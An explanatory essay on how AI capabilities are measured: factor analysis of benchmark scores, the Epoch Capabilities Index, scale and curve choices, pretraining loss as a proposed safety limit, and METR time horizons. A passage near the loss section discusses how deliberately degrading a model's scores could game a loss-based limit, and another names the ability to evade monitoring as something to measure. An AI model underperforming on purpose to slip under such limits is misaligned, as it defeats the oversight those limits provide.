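Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between tests. Spearman's g was the first such factor. The square of a test's loading on a factor is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of their total variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains.

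The resulting percentages are easy to misread. If five benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures this share of the variance:

(1 + 4r) ÷ 5.

If every pair of five benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in standardized scores when r is 0.5 and 90% when r is 0.875. It explains 20% even when the five benchmarks are uncorrelated, and 10% when there are ten uncorrelated benchmarks. A percentage from a study of five benchmarks therefore isn't comparable with one from a study of ten.

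Burnell and colleagues were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), they analysed results from HELM, a large collection of language tasks, and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the sample had only 29 models. Comprehension explained the largest part of the variance that the tests shared, 33%, and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. They also found that instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling, a trade-off that a single total would hide. They warned that the result of any factor analysis depends on which tasks are included.

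In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst proposes a structure and checks how well it fits the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that an acceptable fit needed two factors: a general factor common to every benchmark, and a narrower one that mixed reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, which is 0.81 squared.

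Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal components in the same year. According to the summary of their proposal in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a few components explain much of the variation in scores, and within some model families these components rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

Several newer studies have found a larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component captured 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that researchers usually attribute to g in people. A second component captured 7% and separated GSM8K (school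 word problems) and HumanEval (short programs) from the harder GPQA Diamond and MATH. The study also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test that was not among the five. Including MMLU-Pro might have lowered the 90% considerably.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors to keep after the first. A common check, parallel analysis, compares the factors in the data with those in a same-sized table of random numbers. It supported a single factor for the 156 models but up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where the first explained almost 70% of the variance. But in that paper, using two dimensions or more than three sometimes gave better predictions than using three.

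Results on individual questions allow a finer analysis than benchmark averages. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applies a factor model to such results and interprets its three factors as quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to common misconceptions. It also calculates an uncertainty interval for each model's rank. For the five highest-scoring models on each factor, every interval includes first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of positions, so the results do not show which model leads.

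Most of these studies found one dimension that captures well over half of the variance in test scores. The smaller dimensions change with the tests, the models and the statistical method, so it is still unclear how many capabilities a language model has.

### Why scores rise and fall together

A strong general factor can appear even when the tests measure skills that compete with each other. Four invented models show how:

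| Model | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Small model 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Small model 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Large model 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Large model 2 | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, scores on the programming and law tests correlate at 0.95, and the first component, or general factor, captures 97% of the variance. But of the two large models, the one better at programming is worse at law. Only the large models are worth buying, and the general factor doesn't help a buyer choose between them, although it describes the group of four very well.

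Real samples mix weak and strong models in the same way. Larger models are usually trained with more text and more computation, which improves many skills at once. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Ilić's finding that a general factor also rose with model size. If developers increase size, data and training effort together, scores on different tests will rise together whether a model has one general ability or hundreds of separate ones. Thomson made the same point about human test scores when he showed that many small abilities can produce the same pattern of scores as g.

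Correlations can justify an index as a summary of a population of models. A tester who knows a typical model's scores on eight benchmarks can often make a good guess at the ninth. But correlations can't establish that a single property inside each model causes all its scores. Experiments that change one thing at a time would be better evidence. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model, give one of them extra programming examples, and check which scores improved. If only the programming scores improved, the general factor would look more like a by-product of how developers build models than a single cause. Burnell and colleagues found some evidence for this view when they observed opposite effects of instruction tuning on reasoning and language modelling, although they compared existing models rather than running an experiment.

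### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho and colleagues published the method behind Epoch's index in December 2025. It combines many benchmarks because no single one covers several years of progress. Older models score near zero on new tests, and newer models score near 100% on old ones. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded any model with three scores or fewer.

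The index uses item response theory, as CAISI's estimate did, with this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

- **C** is the capability of the model.
- **D** is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- **σ** is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1.

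CAISI's version had no slope, but Epoch AI's does. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. On the logistic curve, going from 20% to 80% takes 2.77 ÷ α points of capability, where α is the slope. That is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models more sharply but over a narrower range.

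The equation can compare models that have no test in common. In this invented example, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested |
| Q | 73% | 27% |
| R | not tested | 50% |

Model P scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, so its capability is 0. Model Q scores 73% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 1. Q scores only 27% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2, one unit above Q. Model R scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so its capability must also be 2. R is therefore two units above P, but this comparison depends entirely on Q, the only model with scores on both benchmarks.

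Ho and colleagues fitted all the real scores at once. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values kept the estimates from becoming extreme where there was little data.

This procedure leaves the zero and the unit undecided. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled both by fixing the reading test WinoGrande at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 on the old scale, so the conversion is

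index = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) ÷ (2.65 − 1.81).

This formula would put GPT-4 at 125. Epoch now puts it at about 126, after changes to the data and the fitting. The two anchor models fix only two points on the scale, and the assumed curve determines the scores between them.

Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. Epoch now fits the equation with Bayesian statistics, which start with a broad range of possible values for each unknown and use the data to narrow it. The published score is the mean of the resulting distribution, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the value if the equation is right. The anchors have no interval because Epoch fixes their values.

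Ho and colleagues' predictions, which used one number per model, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The prediction errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Burnham, at Epoch, had found two main components in essentially the same data. One resembled the index, and he named the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

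The equation also treats each benchmark as a single item, whatever its size. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even if every answer stayed the same. The weights in the index therefore depend partly on how benchmark makers group their questions into benchmarks.

### Current scores

Epoch published these scores, with 90% intervals, from data of 1 September 2026:

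| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

These figures do not establish whether Opus 5 or Fable 5 was more capable, but GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ranked GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same order, and also found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both organisations use GPQA Diamond, SWE-Bench Verified and questions from the OTIS mock mathematics exam. Epoch also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them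 more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail the leaders.

The frontier has moved since September. The highest score listed on Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* is 173. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two models as the leaders on the index, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Hong tested them on Epoch's own work.

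Epoch refits everything whenever it adds results, so old models' scores change too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the September data and now scores 152. Models with similar scores can also change order. Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier Epoch dataset, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead by September. These shifts are within the published intervals, so they don't suggest a calculation error. But a contract that required "a score of at least 150" would have excluded Opus 4.5 in September and admitted it later, with no change to the model. Citations of a score should therefore include the date of the data.

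Epoch AI also fits separate scores for particular domains. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the domain's benchmarks alone. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 170. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A software company that chose between them by general score would have picked the weaker model for its purposes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) later put Fable 5.1's general score at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

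### Order and distance

Researchers must assume a curve relating score to capability to convert scores into distances between models. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, a score p corresponds to a capability of log(p ÷ (1 − p)) above the benchmark's difficulty. The three values are −1.0, 0 and 2.0, so the gap between the second and third models is twice the gap between the first and second.

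The logistic curve is only one possibility. Statisticians also use the complementary log-log curve, which rises slowly at the bottom and quickly near the top:

score = 1 − e^(−e^(C − D)).

Solving for C − D gives log(−log(1 − p)), and the same three scores become −1.16, −0.37 and 0.75. A third choice is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The three curves imply different gaps:

| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second gap ÷ first |
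|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Clipped straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |

The models are in the same order in every row, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them differ. More test questions would not remove this difference, because the scores in the example are already exact.

Ho and colleagues tried both the logistic curve and the clipped line on a large collection of benchmarks, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation and the clipped line for 86.8%. The data gave no strong reason to prefer either, so the choice between a ratio of 2.0 and one of 1.7 was largely a matter of convention.

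Even if everyone agreed on the predictions, the scale would still be open. Take Ho and colleagues' capability C and define a new number S = e^C. The equation becomes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + (e^D ÷ S)^α),

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the original scale, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are at 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65, so the two steps are nearly equal. On the new scale they are at about 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2, and the second step is almost twice the first. A frontier that rises by a steady 0.55 units a year in C grows by about 73% a year in S. One graph shows a straight line and the other an exponential curve, and no benchmark result can decide between them.

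One practical argument for C is that a given lead multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the two models stand on the scale, much as an Elo lead does in chess. If a collection of tests passed the kind of check needed to answer Michell's objection, equal gaps in C would have a definite meaning in terms of those odds. But they would be gaps in the tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly. A model with three times the odds of solving a programming puzzle need not be three times as good a programmer in any other sense, and its value to an employer might be almost the same or ten times as great.

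CAISI's and Epoch's scores for the same three models show the problem outside the textbook:

| Gap | CAISI | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.6 | 261 points | 3.7 points |
| Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 199 points | 5.7 points |

The CAISI and Epoch indices put GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same order but differ on which gap is larger. CAISI's larger gap is between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and Epoch's is between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of this disagreement may be chance, since Epoch's intervals are several points wide, and the two organisations also weight their benchmarks differently.

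### What the trend can show

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in its *FAQ*, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" whether it starts from 100 or 140, though other things people care about need not be linear in the index. Because it considers the scale linear, Epoch treats the slope of the frontier as the speed of progress. The frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

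It has several reasons for trusting this trend:

- The equation contains no dates and no training computation, so nothing in it forces progress to follow a straight line.
- The estimated speed is fairly stable. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, it stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, around a main estimate of 0.55.
- Capabilities looked only slightly higher on benchmarks whose results the big developers publish than on others. The difference of 0.12 units was small enough to be chance.
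- The index agrees with an independent measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in its logarithm.
- In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures sped up: the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score.

These checks make it unlikely that the trend comes from one odd benchmark, but they do less to rule out a change in benchmarks generally. Benchmark makers want to separate current models, so they write questions just beyond what the best ones can do, often in the fields where models are improving fastest. The index corrects for harder and steeper tests, but the correction assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted and stretched, and it needs enough models to have taken both old and new tests. If a new benchmark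 has a true slope of 2 and the fit gives it a slope of 1, two models scoring 27% and 73% will look two units apart when they are only one unit apart. Progress would then seem to double in speed even if its pace had not changed.

The mix of skills an index measures can also change. If models steadily gain 2 units a year in mathematical reasoning and 1 unit a year in everything else, an index that weights the two equally rises by 1.5 units a year. If newer benchmarks then raise the weight on reasoning to 90%, the index rises by 1.9 units a year, about a quarter faster, even though progress in each skill has not sped up.

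Epoch's results are consistent with this explanation. The three measures that sped up all concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where software can easily check answers, so they are not fully independent of one another. The fourth, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that WeirdML may fall outside the focus of recent training because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Automatic detection is too unreliable to settle the matter. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

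A smooth rescaling, such as the one from C to S, can change the overall shape of the curve, but it would preserve the ratio of the speeds just before and just after a sudden bend, because it stretches both by the same factor. But the figures of 6 and 14 points are averages over long periods, in which models passed through different parts of the scale, so their ratio depends on the scale. Epoch also found that for any one of the three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted progress about as well as a sudden break. There is good evidence that models improved faster on mathematics and programming tests after 2024, but "more than twice as fast" describes Epoch's points and need not hold for capability in any broader sense.

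### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic has adapted the same method for its safety evaluations. According to an independent web guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the adaptation comes from the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview and combines internal benchmarks with external ones. Internal tests can be harder than public tests that the best models have nearly mastered, and their questions are less likely to have leaked into training data.

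Anthropic's internal benchmarks make its scores a different quantity from Epoch's, even though both carry the same name. Capability, difficulty and slope are estimated jointly, so adding benchmarks can change the estimate for every model, including those that never took the new tests. If the internal benchmarks are mostly about programming, models that are good at programming will rise. Anchoring both indices to the same two models would not solve this. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed in between, and the best new models are above both of Epoch's anchors, where no higher anchor limits how far the two scales can diverge.

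A reader who sees a score of 160 from Epoch and 160 from Anthropic therefore can't conclude that the two models are equally capable. Connecting the two scales would require scoring one group of models on both, just as connecting two baskets of benchmarks does. Outsiders could score the models only on Epoch's scale, since they can't run Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

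## Prediction error and task length as candidate quantities

A point on Epoch's or Anthropic's index has no meaning apart from the benchmarks used to calculate it. Two other measures have familiar units. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, and it converts into bits. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to base safety limits partly on log-perplexity, and campaigners for slower AI development have cited the growth of time horizons.

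### Log-perplexity and compression

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p. With natural logarithms, the error is 0 for a token the model was certain of, 0.69 for one it gave a 50% chance, and 2.30 for one it gave a 10% chance. Log-perplexity is the average over all N tokens of the text:

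L = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity. When L is 0.69, perplexity is 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers also call L the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining loss is the value of L after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

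Prediction error also measures compression. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, they can use short codes for tokens the model gives high probability and long codes for the rest. The ideal code for a token with predicted probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so the model's total prediction error on a text gives the size of the smallest file the sender could use to transmit that text with the model.

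*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) builds on this link. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI techniques as ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposes perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that goes further and calls perplexity a possible "shared benchmark for general intelligence". Under this proposal, developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

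Rules based on loss would have an advantage over rules based on the number of training operations, the measure used in the EU's AI Act. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same number of operations, but the model's loss would be lower. Measuring loss also requires no graders and no decisions about which questions are hard.

### OpenAI's trend

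Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements along with the proposal. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the actual next token a typical probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

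METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The data cover 13 models, measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that OpenAI had held out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

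Thirteen models are few for fitting a line with a break, and the break has several possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that publicly known events account for most of it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. The steep line would then reflect a backlog and would flatten once OpenAI had worked through it. Pachocki thinks a similar run of advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

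The flat part of the trend may also be misleading. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's graph puts GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4, though almost three years separate them. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that compresses the text no better will have a log-perplexity of 1.01 instead of 0.91. A log-perplexity of 0.90 with the new tokenizer would then be real progress. This would not explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole graph might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. According to the blog post, the shape is probably not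 an artefact.

### Comparing laboratories

Tokenizers cause a bigger problem when two developers compare their results. Suppose laboratories A and B test their models on the same text of 1,000 characters:

| Laboratory | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Total error | Error per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.20 |
| B | 350 | 0.6 | 210 | 0.21 |

Laboratory B's model has the lower log-perplexity, but laboratory A's would compress the text better, to about 289 bits compared with about 303 for B's. B's average is lower only because its tokenizer divides the text into smaller pieces, each of which is easier to predict.

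Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on log-perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would not be hard. The arithmetic is simple, since measuring log-perplexity per character instead of per token removes the problem.

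Choosing the text is harder. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that each company measured loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. Equal proportional improvements can still produce different slopes. If both models in the example compressed the text 10% better, log-perplexity would fall by 0.08 at laboratory A and by 0.06 at laboratory B. The percentage change would be the same at both, and so would the ratio between an earlier and a later rate, such as METR's factor of seven.

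A national measurement institute could solve much of this by keeping a secret text, running every developer's base model on it and reporting bits per character. The result would be as well defined as the face matcher's error rate, but just as narrow. A model that predicts OpenAI's code well may not predict contracts or medical notes as well, so someone would have to decide how much of each to include.

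### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A finished model has also gone through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. According to oaoage, Kaplan sees three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit:

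- It does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can move the number by changing how they arrange training or format the evaluation.
- A limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the capability index shows how large the omission can be. These are the figures for four OpenAI models:

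| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their index values are 130, 133 and 140.

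The index is also imperfect, since its values depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. But o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and a gap of 22 points is much too large to attribute to a few unusual tests. If a regulator concerned with what a released model can do had set a limit on loss alone, it would have applied equally to GPT-4o and o3.

Loss can also mislead about a base model, because it averages over every token and most tokens are routine. In a passage of 100 tokens, for example, the only one that matters to the reader might be the answer to a calculation. Model X gives each routine token a probability of 99% and the correct answer 5%. Model Y gives each routine token 95% and the correct answer 90%. X has a log-perplexity of about 0.040 and Y about 0.052, so X predicts the passage better even though it will nearly always get the answer wrong. In practice, models that improve on routine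 tokens probably tend to improve on decisive ones too, but the definition of loss doesn't guarantee this.

A developer who wants to stay on the permitted side of a loss limit would cheat by making its model score worse. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to increase perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim thought that most other plausible metrics would be easier to game, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be simple. An institute could make this harder by testing on secret text, but could not rule it out, since a developer could make the model slightly worse at predicting text in general.

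Kaplan wants several measures instead of one, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements", so the two companies disagree more about how much to rely on loss than about whether to use it.

Their data also raise a question about the 2026 acceleration. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while Epoch's index and METR's own capability measure, the MCI, did not. To explain this gap, METR hypothesized in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as reasoning tokens. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

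The trend in loss can break while the index rises steadily. In a hypothetical case, models gain ten index points every year. At first, two of those points come from pretraining and eight from better use of long reasoning, but later eight come from pretraining and two from reasoning. Progress in pretraining becomes four times as fast without changing the index's rate of growth. A reader who had only the loss curve would conclude that AI progress had accelerated sharply. The index would not show the change in the source of progress.

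### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time horizons measure the finished system, including its reasoning and tools, so they include the gains that pretraining loss omits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One short task, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies.

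METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. Each task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ is the same logistic curve as in Epoch's equation.

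The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is 0, so the chance of success is 50%. The equation is close to the item response theory behind CAISI's and Epoch's scores, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long people take to complete it instead of being estimated from the models' results.

With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula reduces to h ÷ (h + t). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes then has these chances of success:

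| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The example is close to a real case. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. A company that can't check the output would care about the horizon at a much higher success rate, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at rates like 95%. METR's calculation uses the time a task takes humans and ignores how long the AI takes, so a horizon of 60 minutes doesn't mean that a model can work for an hour.

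Horizons have grown enormously. Kwa and colleagues estimated that they had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. A news report of November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months. METR's later estimates include the values that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March for two Claude models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data, give the figure for GPT-4:

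| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |

METR had meanwhile enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, so these estimates do not all come from the same version of the test.

### Whose hours, and on which tasks

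Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon formally. They consider tasks drawn from a distribution D and let p(t) be a model's average chance of success on those that take a person time t. The model's horizon at success rate q is the length t at which p(t) = q. This is a proper measurand if longer tasks are always harder on average and somebody specifies both D and the person whose time defines t.

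A model's time horizon depends heavily on whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues tried METR's method on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A model that succeeds half the time on changes that take a maintainer one hour therefore has a horizon of one hour based on maintainers' times, or 5 to 18 hours based on contractors' times. In this experiment, the agents performed about as well as contractors' times predicted and worse than maintainers' times predicted. A firm whose experienced staff know its systems well should therefore expect an AI with a 12-hour horizon to succeed less than half the time on tasks that take those staff 12 hours.

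Time horizons also depend on choices about how to time the human attempts. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and those who gave up might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by another LessWrong user, ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

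Doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, however. For example, if METR had given the longest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look too short, and the trend would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

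The distribution of tasks affects both the horizons and their growth. Using models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks but about 70 days on SWE-Bench Verified. Some of the difference may arise because that benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the software. The agents also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, though performance on them improved at a similar rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that some problems, including simple spatial reasoning, take people seconds but are hard for AI. Other tasks would take people an extremely long time but AI very little. A collection with many tasks of either kind would give the same model a very different horizon.

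### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally and explained that the uncertainty was so large because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. Only a few long ones still provided information about its limit, and METR had more often had to guess how long those would take humans.

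Adding longer tasks requires many more hours of human work. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so four attempts at each of four month-long tasks would take 2,672 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work in the entire original study. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the larger collection, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

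METR's next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

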